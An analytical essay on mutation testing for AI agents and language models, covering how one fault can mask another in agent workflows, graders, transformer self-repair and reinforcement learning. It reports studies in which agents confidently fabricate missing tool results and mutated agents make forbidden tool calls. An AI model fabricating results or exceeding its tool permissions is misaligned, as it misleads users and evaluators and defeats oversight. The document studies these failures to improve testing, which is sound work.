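A test scenario in *AgentAssay* consists of an input, the properties the output should have, and a grader. The agent runs each scenario many times. The verdict is Pass if the whole confidence interval for the pass rate lies at or above a threshold, Fail if the whole interval lies below it, and Inconclusive otherwise. A suite kills a mutant if at least one scenario shows a changed verdict, a large enough difference in pass rates, or a shift in the distribution of outputs or of features such as the number of steps.

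Read literally, the condition on verdicts produces false kills. In one of the framework's own examples, the threshold is 0.85 and there are 200 runs, so a Pass requires at least 180 successes. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% reaches 180 in about 56% of batches and is usually rated Inconclusive in the rest. Two batches from the same agent would therefore get different verdicts about half the time, and a mutant that changes nothing would be counted as killed just as often. A remark in the text describes the condition as a flip between Pass and Fail. If that is the intended rule, the problem nearly disappears.

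The condition on distributions offers the best protection against masking, since two faults can leave the pass rate unchanged and still change how the agent works. The framework condenses each run into a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 measurements, including tool use, number of steps, output length, errors and cost, and compares whole fingerprints with a multivariate test. In the experiments every agent passed every time, so comparing pass rates detected nothing, while the fingerprints reached a reported detection rate of 0.86. But the paper describes the detected changes only broadly, as shifts in token distributions, response patterns and step structures, and it leaves experiments with deliberately induced regressions for later, so the 0.86 doesn't measure how often the method detects known faults, either singly or in pairs.

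The framework uses the standard mutation score, which is the share of killable mutants that the suite kills. It also scores each class of operator separately, so a team can see, for example, that its suite detects missing tools but not missing instructions.

### The adequacy theorem

A mutation score describes faults that somebody injected. What a team wants to know is whether the suite will catch a real regression, which may consist of several changes at once. *AgentAssay* answers with a theorem. Suppose a suite has a mutation score of at least $\tau$, and a regression has a behavioral impact of at least $\delta$. If the coupling effect holds, then

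$$P(\text{the suite detects the regression}) \ge \tau\left(1 - e^{-\delta/\delta_0}\right),$$

where $\delta_0$ is the average impact of a single mutation. With a score of 0.9, the guarantee is 57% for a regression as large as an average mutation and 86% for one three times as large.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Assume that single mutations can reproduce the regression when applied one after another: $A^* \approx m_L \circ \dots \circ m_1(A)$. Their separate impacts add up to at least $\delta$.
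2. A suite with score $\tau$ misses any given one of these mutations with probability at most $1-\tau$.
3. To miss the regression, the suite must miss all $L$ mutations.
4. If the misses are independent, this happens with probability at most $(1-\tau)^L$. Since $L$ is at least $\delta/\delta_0$, the probability is at most $e^{-\tau\delta/\delta_0}$.
5. The suite therefore detects the regression with probability at least $1 - e^{-\tau\delta/\delta_0}$, which is never less than $\tau(1 - e^{-\delta/\delta_0})$.

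Step 3 does not follow from the earlier steps. The formal assumption in step 1 is only that the regression has parts. The kills in step 2 come from running agents with one fault each, whereas the regression is an agent with all the faults. Step 3 requires the kill set $K_{AB}$ to be non-empty whenever $K_A$ or $K_B$ is, so the proof assumes that suite-level masking never happens. This assumption is stronger than the classic coupling effect, which Offutt regarded as probabilistic.

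An invented case with two of the framework's own operators shows how step 3 can fail. An agent answers questions about return deadlines from a list of policy documents, ordered oldest first. Its prompt includes an instruction to follow the last document. Without that instruction, the model follows the first. Fault A deletes the instruction, so the agent follows the oldest policy and gives the wrong deadline. Fault B reverses the list, so the agent follows the last document, which is now the oldest, and is wrong again. With both faults, the agent follows the first document, which is now the newest, and every answer is right. If other documents reach the agent by a route that the reversal doesn't affect, they still arrive oldest first, and the agent will get those answers wrong. A suite that doesn't test that route will pass the agent anyway.

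The suite scores 1 on these two faults but has zero chance of detecting the pair. Whether this contradicts the theorem depends on which inputs are used to measure "impact", and the framework never specifies them. If impact is measured on the suite's own scenarios, the pair has none, so the bound is zero and the theorem is true but useless. If it is measured on the agent's behavior in deployment, the impact can be large, and the bound is wrong.

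The theorem's condition on the impacts is also backwards, because it admits the pairs that a suite is likely to miss and excludes those that a suite would probably notice. It requires the separate impacts to add up to at least the joint impact. Sub-additive pairs meet this requirement, including those that mask each other completely. Synergistic pairs violate it because they do more damage together than their parts do separately.

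The exponential in the bound adds nothing. Once step 3 is granted, a suite that detects any one part detects the whole, and it detects a given part with probability at least $\tau$. That is already a better guarantee than the theorem's, with no need for independence or for a minimum number of parts. Everything therefore rests on step 3. Without it, the most one can claim is

$$P(\text{the suite detects the regression}) \ge \tau c,$$

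where $c$ is the probability that a suite which detects at least one part alone also detects the whole. The proof sets $c$ to 1. In the Java experiment by Gopinath and colleagues, where the suites detected all 1,126 pairs, a value near 1 would be reasonable for random pairs. An agent's faults often meet in one shared prompt and one shared model, and it is hard to see why the Java figure should carry over.

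### Experiments without mutation scores

*AgentAssay* says its appendix justifies the coupling effect for agents, but the appendix only formalizes the assumption and then proceeds to the proof. The paper acknowledges in its discussion of threats to validity that the effect "has not been empirically validated at scale" for changes to prompts and tools, and offers its own experiments as initial evidence.

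Those experiments provide no evidence on this point. They cover 7,605 trials with five models in three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code). One of the seven configurations in the first phase is called "mutation analysis" and accounts for 750 runs, with 50 trials for each model and task. The results for that phase consist of token counts, costs and response times. They include no mutation score, list of killed mutants or compound mutant.

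The last omission is odd, because under "composability", one of the framework's design principles, two mutations that each make sense alone should together model a realistic compound change. The twelve operators form 66 pairs of different operators, and even a few mutants from each pair would have given a rough value for $c$.

### Fourteen faults in ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran their mutants and counted the kills. They used ten multi-agent workflows, with 49 agents and 47 tools in total, in the style of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building such systems. Their mutations alter the structure around the model, whereas earlier mutation tools for neural networks alter the trained model itself. A workflow's specification lists which tools each agent may call, which calls the system must block, and which other agents each agent may hand a conversation to. Each of the 14 mutation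 operators changes this specification in one place.

They use three criteria for a kill:

- **K-Struct** compares the tools called, the blocked calls and the handoffs, regardless of order.
- **K-Outcome** compares the order of tool calls and handoffs, and whether the agent completes the task or declines it.
- **K-Safety** registers a kill when an agent in the mutant successfully calls a tool that the original forbids it to use.

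None of these compares the content of an answer. If a fault makes the airline desk confidently state the wrong baggage allowance, the agent has still "completed the task", and the mutant survives unless the sequence of steps also changed. The theory of coupling predicts the most masking when a verdict has only two values.

The tests come from the specification too. For the airline desk, Kahani and Bagherzadeh derive 13 obligations: reach each agent (3), use each permitted tool (2), make each handoff (4) and try each forbidden call (4). A language model turns each obligation into one user message. The full suite, T-Struct, contains all the obligations of a workflow. Three smaller suites stand in for common practice:

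- T-Dev\* imitates a developer's quick check and covers what lies within two handoffs of the first agent.
- T-E2E\* imitates a task benchmark, with one test for reaching each agent and one for using a tool, if the agent has any.
- T-Rand\* is a random tenth of the obligations.

The operators produced 1,873 mutants, of which the study ran 1,084 to limit the cost. With three repeats per test, this took 29,601 agent runs, all on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and by now dated model. The suites achieved these mutation scores:

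| Suite | K-Struct (983 killable) | K-Outcome (1,010 killable) | K-Safety (177 killable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Dev\* | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| T-E2E\* | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| T-Rand\* | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| T-Struct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Even the best of the smaller suites misses 28% of the structural faults and 44% of the safety faults. Because none of them detects nearly all the single faults, the classic coupling effect does not guarantee that any of them will detect paired faults.

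The scores vary widely by type of fault. The next table uses K-Outcome.

| Change to the workflow | Killable, of those run | T-Dev\* | T-E2E\* | T-Rand\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a handoff | 39 of 40 | 0.769 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Redirect a handoff | 95 of 96 | 0.684 | 0.474 | 0.389 |
| Reverse a handoff | 35 of 36 | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.657 |
| Add a spurious handoff | 112 of 120 | 0.554 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
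| Take a permitted tool away | 62 of 63 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.710 |
| Replace a permitted tool with another | 154 of 157 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.682 |
| Make a tool return errors or malformed data | 62 of 80 | 0.726 | 0.258 | 0.113 |
| Rename a tool | 45 of 45 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.867 |
| Turn a forbidden call into a permitted one | 125 of 126 | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
| Forbid a permitted call | 63 of 63 | 0.968 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
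| Remove a restriction | 100 of 126 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Remove an agent | 38 of 38 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.789 |
| Swap two agents' instructions | 43 of 47 | 0.628 | 0.605 | 0.442 |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 37 of 47 | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

Faults that take something away from an agent are easy to catch, since some ordinary request soon fails. Removing a restriction is the hardest fault to catch, with scores of 0.19 to 0.28. A likely reason is that the original system records a blocked call and the mutant doesn't, so a test can detect the difference only if it gets the agent to attempt the call, which the smaller suites rarely do. Kahani and Bagherzadeh instead attribute the low scores to the fault giving an agent a new ability that it seldom uses unprompted. But by their own definition, the mutation operator adds no permission, so the agent still can't use the tool, and none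 of the 126 mutants made a forbidden call.

The operator that turns a forbidden call into a permitted one makes two edits, removing the restriction and adding a permission. Removing the restriction alone led to a forbidden call in 0 of 126 mutants, while both edits together did so in 116 of 126. Adding the permission alone would presumably do nothing, because the system would still block the call, but the study's rules exclude specifications that permit and forbid the same call. Written as two edits, this is a synergistic pair, but the catalog counts it as a single fault. Whether a fault is first-order therefore depends on how finely the catalog divides changes, for workflows as much as for model swaps.

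### Why the full suite scores 1.000

T-Struct necessarily scores 1.000 because of how the study counts mutants. A mutant enters the denominator only if it is "live-killable", meaning that at least one obligation connected to the changed element detects it when the study runs it. T-Struct contains every obligation, so any mutant it misses is excluded from the count. Kahani and Bagherzadeh state that T-Struct serves as a reference point for the other suites.

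The rule treats a mutant that no test detects as equivalent to the original. Under K-Struct, 101 of the 1,084 mutants drop out. Some of these surely behave like the original, but others look like real faults. For example, 18 of the 80 mutants with a broken tool drop out under K-Outcome, though a tool that returns errors or garbage does not behave like a working one. Under K-Safety, ten mutants that permit the forbidden call drop out because no test happened to lead the agent to make that call.

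The same rule for computing the denominator would work worse for pairs of faults. If the study were repeated with two faults per mutant, a pair whose faults masked each other in every test would not be live-killable, so it would be left out of the denominator. T-Struct would then score 1.000 again, however many masked pairs there were. Scoring pairs requires evidence from outside the suite that each pair differs from the original.

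For one pair of faults in the airline desk, the single-fault score is misleading under one criterion, K-Safety. Fault A permits the question-answering agent to change seats. A test in T-Struct triggers this forbidden call, so fault A alone is killed under K-Safety. Fault B removes the handoff from triage to the question-answering agent. With both faults present, no conversation reaches that agent, so the forbidden call never happens and the pair is not killed under K-Safety. The pair is still killed under K-Struct because the handoff is missing, so a team that uses all the criteria would learn about the missing handoff but not the seat-change permission.

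To save money, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each mutant only on the tests connected to the changed element, reasoning that a change at a single site should show its effects there. This depends on the mutants being first-order. With two faults, an effect could also appear on a test connected to neither, so an experiment on pairs would need a wider selection of tests. Their list of threats to validity does not discuss higher-order mutants, but elsewhere they explain that they left pairs out because the catalog of operators is small and agent runs are expensive. At the study's average of about nine tests per mutant, the 595 pairs of the airline desk alone would take some 16,000 runs. They propose selected higher-order operators as future work, to capture "the multi-change regressions that first-order mutants miss", which suggests that they expect such regressions to exist, although they have no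 figures on how common they are.

An experiment on pairs would also have to deal with noise. If the unchanged workflow departs from its usual behavior in 10% of runs, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two of three runs do so, which the study would count as a kill. Over nine independent tests, the chance that at least one kills a mutant that changes nothing is 23%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that some kills are flaky but don't report how many. A smaller pilot ranked T-Struct first and the random suite last, as the main study did, which supports the comparison between suites but not the absolute scores.

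This noise somewhat inflates the scores for single faults. For pairs, it biases the result in favor of the coupling effect, because a masked pair looks like the original on every test and a false kill would record it as detected. K-Safety is the exception because the original system blocks forbidden calls, so they cannot occur by chance alone.

### Tools that mutate prompts

Teams can try this on their own evaluations with small open-source tools from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyPI's *muteval* page lists 22 operators that degrade a system's prompt, retrieved documents, tool outputs or model. The tool first checks that the suite passes on the original system and does not compute a score if it fails. It then runs the suite on each mutant and reports the share killed with a 95% confidence interval. It can repeat each run and take a majority verdict. To guard against the false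 kills described above, it does not count a kill if the original system also produces the output in question.

In the example on the page, the suite kills 7 of 21 mutants, a score of 33% with an interval from 17% to 55%. Another 11 mutants are "inert" because they did not change the system's output on the test cases. Without them, the score is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The three survivors include one mutant that lacks the instruction to answer only from the supplied documents and one that reverses the instruction to admit not knowing. Excluding inert mutants makes sense when the aim is to find missing checks, but a pair of faults that cancel in the output would also be inert and would therefore be excluded from the higher score.

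PyPI's *llm-mutation* page describes a simpler tool with six fixed text edits, such as deleting a prohibition, deleting a requirement or widening the range of permitted topics. The tool needs no language model to produce the mutants. The page recommends a score of at least 80% before release and calls a suite that reaches 90% "comprehensive". Neither page mentions mutants that combine two edits, so a suite rated "comprehensive" may never have been run on a prompt with two faults.

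## Where in an AI system can one fault hide another?

The effect of a fault can disappear in routing, tool calls, later agents, the layers of the model or the grader before it reaches the score in a test report. Most of the evidence on where this happens comes from experiments with only one broken part, and some comes from ordinary software.

### Faults that never run

A fault has no effect if the system never reaches it. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's airline service desk, for example, fault A lets the question-answering agent change seats, and fault B removes the handoff that is the only route to that agent. The table shows the expected results of a single test, which asks the question-answering agent to change a seat. Nobody has run the pair, so the entries come from the definitions of the kill criteria.

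| Faults present | What happens in the test | K-Struct | K-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | handoff, then a blocked seat change | no kill | no kill |
| A (seat change permitted) | handoff, then a successful seat change | kill | kill |
| B (handoff removed) | no handoff, no seat change | kill | no kill |
| A and B | no handoff, no seat change | kill | no kill |

With both faults, K-Safety finds no forbidden call. K-Struct still raises an alarm, but the last two rows are identical, so the alarm doesn't reveal the permission fault. A developer will see that the handoff is missing and restore it, which will let the agent change seats. Rerunning the whole suite would reveal this, but rerunning only the test for the repaired handoff would not.

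An agent can also miss a fault without any broken routing. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of tool faults, attaches two of its faults, a missing tool and a changed tool format, to tools that the reference solution uses. These faults still occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials, because the agent didn't always call the tool. If a tester injected both at once and they occurred independently, both would occur in only about 53% of trials. An experiment on pairs therefore has to record which faults occurred, or it will count many single-fault runs as evidence about pairs.

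An agent can score highly without having coped with a fault. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), one agent had to convert units while its tools were failing. It called no tool and did the conversions from memory. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Memory is good enough for converting miles to kilometres, but not for exchange rates. Suppose fault A breaks a currency tool, and a test catches it because the agent reports an error. If fault B also deletes the instruction to use the tool, the agent may answer from memory, and the test passes as long as the remembered rate is close enough.

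### Later steps that absorb errors

Even when faulty code runs, a later step can turn its wrong value into the right output, which is the failed error propagation mentioned earlier. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A line should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. For the input 4, the program computes 12 instead of 6, so it returns 0 instead of 2. For the input 5, it computes 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output is right. The same happens for every odd positive input, so a tester who tried only 1, 3, 5 and 7 would miss the fault.

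The remainder line hides errors because it discards information. A measure called squeeziness, which *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes, puts a number on the loss:

$$S(f) = H(I) - H(O),$$

where $H(I)$ and $H(O)$ are the entropies of a function's inputs and outputs, that is, how many bits of information each carries. If the remainder line receives one of 16 consecutive numbers, all equally likely, it takes in 4 bits and passes on 2, so its squeeziness is 2 bits. David Clark and Robert Hierons found a strong correlation between squeeziness and fault masking. The measure is only a rough guide to a particular fault, though. Two unrelated numbers leave the same remainder one time in four, but the right and wrong values in this example do so half the time, because the fault makes them vary together.

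Estimates of how often errors vanish in this way differ enormously. The earlier studies that Jahangirova and colleagues list report rates from 7.4% to 78%, partly because some of them count every run in which faulty code executed and the output was right, even if no wrong value ever arose. Their own experiment compares the internal values of faulty and repaired programs, using real bugs from a public collection called Defects4J. The results depend on how far the check is from the fault:

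- When they tested individual methods, no error vanished in 258,372 runs. Either the fault showed outside the method or it had not produced a wrong internal value at the points they checked.
- With artificially injected faults in individual methods, errors vanished in 3.7% of runs.
- When they ran a whole program, a JavaScript compiler, and checked only its final output, errors from real bugs vanished in 60 of 528 runs, or 11.4%.

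The 11.4% figure comes from one program, and a single bug accounts for 41 of the 60 cases. Of the 22 bugs that the runs reached, 18 showed no vanished errors. The rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for other systems, but it makes sense that errors vanish more often when more steps follow them. Most agent evaluations resemble the whole-program test because they check a final answer after many steps.

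In these studies, an otherwise correct program absorbs the effect of one fault. For a second fault to mask the first, it has to add a step that absorbs the first fault's effect or make an existing step absorb too much. Retries can do this. Suppose a booking tool makes the booking but times out before it can confirm. The agent reports a failure, and a test that checks for a confirmation catches the fault. Then a developer adds a retry that resends the whole request without checking for an earlier booking. The second call succeeds, the agent gets its confirmation and the test passes, even though the customer now has two bookings.

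Retries work well enough to make masking a realistic worry. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the responses of an agent's real tools, then replays them with one response altered. On the weakest of the five agents tested, a retry raised success under timeout faults from as little as 30% to 100%, so a suite that checked only for success would no longer detect those timeouts. With stale data, success stayed at about three or four in ten whatever the mitigation, presumably because a week-old value looks valid and gives the agent no reason to try again.

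An agent can also cover up a tool fault by inventing the missing result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested this with nine kinds of fault and 30 multi-step tasks, using real files, a database and a local web server. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases and confidently fabricated a result in 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault. The kind of fault affected the outcome more than the model did. Partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs, while agents that were denied access outright tended to report the failure honestly.

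One fault can hide another when a test records only whether the agent answered or declined. If a tool denies access, the agent declines and the test fails, so the fault is easy to detect. If a second fault also deletes the agent's instruction to report missing data, the agent may make up an answer instead, and the test passes. A test with a known right answer would usually catch the fabrication.

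In a system with several agents, a later agent may hide a fault in an earlier one by correcting its mistakes. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes errors that pass downstream, errors that a later agent corrects, and right answers that a later agent wrongly overrides. A fault that causes wrongful overrides can also hide a fault in the earlier agent. Suppose fault A makes the first agent answer every yes/no question wrongly, and a healthy reviewer accepts its answers. Fault B makes the reviewer reverse every answer it receives. Either fault alone makes every final answer wrong, but together they make every final answer right. On questions with four options, a reviewer that replaces each answer with one of the other three at random would restore the right answer only a third of the time.

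Real faults are rarely this extreme, but the example also shows that it matters which output a test checks. The first agent's own answers are still wrong, so a test that checks them would catch fault A with or without fault B. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), which models how errors spread between agents, likewise finds that the predicted spread depends on where the error enters, which output counts as the result, and how the agents are connected.

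### Networks that make up for missing parts

Trained networks can compensate for damage even if nobody programmed a fallback. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Researchers find out what a part does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average or its output on some other text.

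In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the top-scoring token, and late MLP layers, which normally push that token's score down, pushed it down less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout. Training methods like dropout, which switch parts of a network off at random, had been an earlier explanation for why networks learn to compensate.

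That experiment did a lot of damage by removing a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text from the models' training data. They measured self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the right token's final score minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so that the model did better without it. Possibly 30% of the repair comes from rescaling and involves no backup part. The model rescales its running total before computing the scores, and removing a head usually makes that total smaller, so the rescaling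 amplifies what is left.

Compensation turns the problem of masking around, as a toy model from McGrath and colleagues makes clear. A main part normally outputs $x = u$. A backup outputs nothing while the main part is working, and outputs $u$ when it isn't. The result is the sum of the two:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

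When both parts work, $y = u + 0 = u$. If we remove the main part, the backup takes over and $y = 0 + u = u$. If we remove only the backup, the main part gives $y = u$. The output falls to 0 only when we remove both. Neither removal alone changes the output, so the two form an extreme synergistic pair. A suite may well catch the joint removal, but a tester who makes only single removals would never try it. The tester would probably also classify both single removals as equivalent mutants and exclude them from the mutation score.

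Something close to one fault hiding another happens in GPT-2 small, a well-studied early language model. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

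Gong and colleagues also construct a model in which a completely dormant backup and a part that does nothing have the same activity, the same sensitivity and the same effect when removed. They use it to prove that no score based on these single-part measurements can distinguish the two while the main part is present. They therefore remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without its main heads, and measure how much the effect grows. This method ranks a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing heads only from the intact model and 50% for guessing.

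The method depends on knowing which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backups ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time. An evaluation team rarely knows its model in such detail. For example, a team that wants a smaller model could easily test the removal of each head separately, find that hundreds of the removals pass, and then remove all of those heads together.

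Whether backups are really dormant is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair comes from parts that already work against the main signal in the intact model. When the signal weakens, so does the opposition. They test this by turning the signal down gradually, in models that judge statements true or false. Write $\lambda = 1$ for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the reversed signal. The contribution of a later part $r$ then follows a straight line,

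$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\gamma_r$ is negative for a part that opposes the signal and positive for one that passes it on. Of 81 later parts in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted two others to within a median of 9% of each part's range. There was no threshold at which a backup switched on.

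The two accounts imply different results for single-fault checks. Removing a dormant backup alone changes nothing. Removing a part that opposes the right answer raises the model's margin for that answer, so a check for changes in either direction might detect the removal, but a check only for drops would not. Ahmad and colleagues have the better evidence on how the response grows. In GPT-2 small, they found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all of them opposing. But they selected parts by the words those parts promote or suppress, and the line holds only between the normal and the fully reversed signal. They also concede that other smooth curves could fit. Some backups may be dormant while others are not.

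Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added, even when no component has been removed. The average cosine similarity between neighboring contributions was about −0.2, so if the two are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction grows when the first contribution is stronger, so the next layer could partly cancel a fault that makes one layer's output too strong. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so it can't be what produces GPT-2's backup heads.

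All of these experiments measure scores inside small models, and most of the compensation is partial. Partial compensation can still hide a fault from an evaluation, because the model's answer changes only if another token overtakes the top one.

### Verdicts and totals that hide differences

Even if an error survives to the final answer, the grader and the report can still discard it. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly before answering, and compares a model's answer after four passes with its final answer. On 128 multiple-choice questions, 24 answers changed from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong option to another. Pass/fail verdicts on each question would show only 31 of these 61 changes, and the total score shows only a net gain of 17 questions, or 13.28 percentage points.

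Researchers who compress language models encountered the same problem, and Dutta and colleagues proposed counting "flips", which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) defines as the share of answers that change although accuracy does not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports flips in each direction separately for reworded questions. Rewording lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, by 1.3 percentage points on 419 questions, a net loss of about five. The model could have lost five correct answers and gained none, or lost 50 and gained 45, and separate counts distinguish these cases.

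Flips also tend to happen on the same questions. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to French texts and found that 83% to 96% of the flips from right to wrong occurred in the quarter of questions where the model's original lead for its answer was smallest. If faults behave like these edits, two separate faults will often affect the same narrow-lead questions, and a small shift from the second could undo a small shift from the first.

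For two faults to cancel in a total, they don't need to affect the same questions, as in the earlier example of the lenient grader. The fault can also be in how the report counts. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Fault A slows down a tool, so 10 questions time out and count as wrong. The agent would have got 8 of them right, and the score falls to 0.72. Fault B is in the script that calculates the score: it leaves out questions that time out. With fault B alone nothing times out, so the score stays at 0.80. With both faults, the agent has 72 right answers out of 90, and the score is

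$$\frac{72}{90} = 0.80.$$

Whatever the numbers, leaving out timeouts restores the original accuracy exactly if they affect easy and hard questions equally. If they affect mostly hard questions, which seems more likely for a slow tool, the faulty report will show an improvement. A test that also checked the number of graded questions would catch the pair.

Rules for dealing with random variation can hide faults as well. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that an agent with permission to make a forbidden call only sometimes makes it unless a test provokes it. If the agent makes the call in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of a kill under their two-out-of-three rule is

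$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

At $p = 0.8$, the chance of a kill is about 90%. If a second fault sends half of the conversations to another agent, $p$ falls to 0.4 and the chance of a kill drops to 35%, although the forbidden call still happens in two runs out of five. The majority vote therefore makes partial masking look much more complete than it is. For forbidden calls, which can't be false alarms, a better criterion would be a single occurrence, which raises the chance of a kill at $p = 0.4$ to $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%.

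## Have second-order faults been tried on AI systems?

Researchers have tried second-order faults on small neural networks they trained themselves, but apparently not yet on language models or agents built from them. In the most informative experiment, described in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) put 29 pairs of faults into programs that learn by trial and error. No pair escaped all the tests, but in many cases fewer tests detected the pair than detected its parts.

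### Faults before and after training

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training mutation, a tester changes the training data or program, for example by mislabeling some examples or setting the wrong learning rate, and then trains a new network. In post-training mutation, the tester edits a trained network directly, for example by adding noise to its weights.

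Editing a finished network is far cheaper. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, cite a comparison on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The post-training tool needed less than 49 minutes, and the pre-training tool more than 123 hours. But *TEASMA* (2023) notes the criticism that direct edits don't represent real faults well, and Ahmed and Makedonski (2025) found that pre-training mutants resembled the real bugs in four public collections more closely. (They also report stronger "coupling", but they mean the link between a mutant and a real fault, not between single and paired faults.)

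A single fault is harder to define in an AI system than in ordinary software. One wrong line in a training program can alter every weight in the network, so a mutant that is first-order in the code may change millions of numbers in the trained model. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) warns that the hypotheses behind mutation testing do not apply straightforwardly to machine learning.

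### Kills when training is random

Training usually starts from random weights, so the same program produces a different network each time. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 healthy agents with one learning algorithm on a simulated moon landing. The average reward was 155, with a standard deviation of 84. Two training runs of the same correct program could easily produce agents that score 70 and 240, so a difference between one healthy agent and one faulty agent might be due to chance.

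DeepMutation, a tool that Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, counted a detection whenever the original and mutated networks gave different outputs for a test input. It averaged over several versions of a network, but the comparison made no allowance for chance. According to Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella later showed that detections based on single runs are unreliable.

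*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) replaced the earlier kill criterion with a statistical rule. It derived 35 mutation operators from real faults and trained each mutant repeatedly. The rule compares the accuracies of a group of healthy networks and a group of mutants on the same test set. It counts a kill if the p-value is below 0.05 and the two averages differ by at least half a standard deviation. If the experiment has too few networks to detect the difference reliably, the result is inconclusive.

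The rule makes masking easier in two ways. First, it uses only accuracy over the whole test set, so ten thousand test inputs count as one test. Two faults can therefore cancel even if they affect different inputs, as with the lenient grader.

Second, the threshold can make partial compensation look like masking. Suppose healthy networks average 90% accuracy with a standard deviation of one point. Fault A lowers the average to 88.8%, fault B lowers it to 88.9%, and both together lower it to 89.6%. The pair is only sub-additive, since the network still performs worse than a healthy one. But the remaining drop is 0.4 standard deviations, so the rule would count a kill for each fault alone but not for the pair.

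Such compensation is quite plausible in training. Practitioners often raise the learning rate when they use larger batches of examples, so a learning rate that is too high and a batch size that is too large may roughly offset each other. If the network is as good as the original, the pair does no harm until someone corrects only one of them.

### Pairs of faults in reinforcement learning

Tambon and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. They used three common algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in LunarLander, it fires a spacecraft's engines to land. The faults they tested include noise in the reward, a failure to record the end of an episode, and the wrong activation function (the formula that determines how a neuron responds to its inputs).

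The tests were modified versions of the tasks. A search procedure changed the masses of the cart and pole, or the gravity acting on the spacecraft and the power of its side engines, until healthy agents were about to perform differently. It produced four to nine test environments for each combination of task and algorithm.

To build second-order mutants, the researchers discarded faults that every environment killed, because these were too easy, and faults that none killed. They put two of the remaining faults into the same training program and trained 20 agents from different random starting points. They ran these agents in the same environments as the single-fault agents.

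The study used two rules for deciding whether a fault was detected, or "killed". The first, R, applies the DeepCrime test to rewards instead of accuracy. The second, DtR, repeatedly draws groups of ten agents and tests whether healthy groups differ more from faulty groups than from each other. DtR killed more of the single faults overall, but some of the extra kills may be spurious because repeated draws from the same 20 agents are not independent evidence.

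A pair is subsuming if fewer environments kill it than kill at least one of its faults alone.

| Task and algorithm | Kill rule | Pairs | Subsuming pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | R | 3 | 2 |
| CartPole, A2C | R | 3 | 1 |
| LunarLander, PPO | R | 1 | 0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | R | 5 | 3 |
| LunarLander, PPO | DtR | 6 | 5 |
| LunarLander, A2C | DtR | 14 | 8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | DtR | 3 | 3 |

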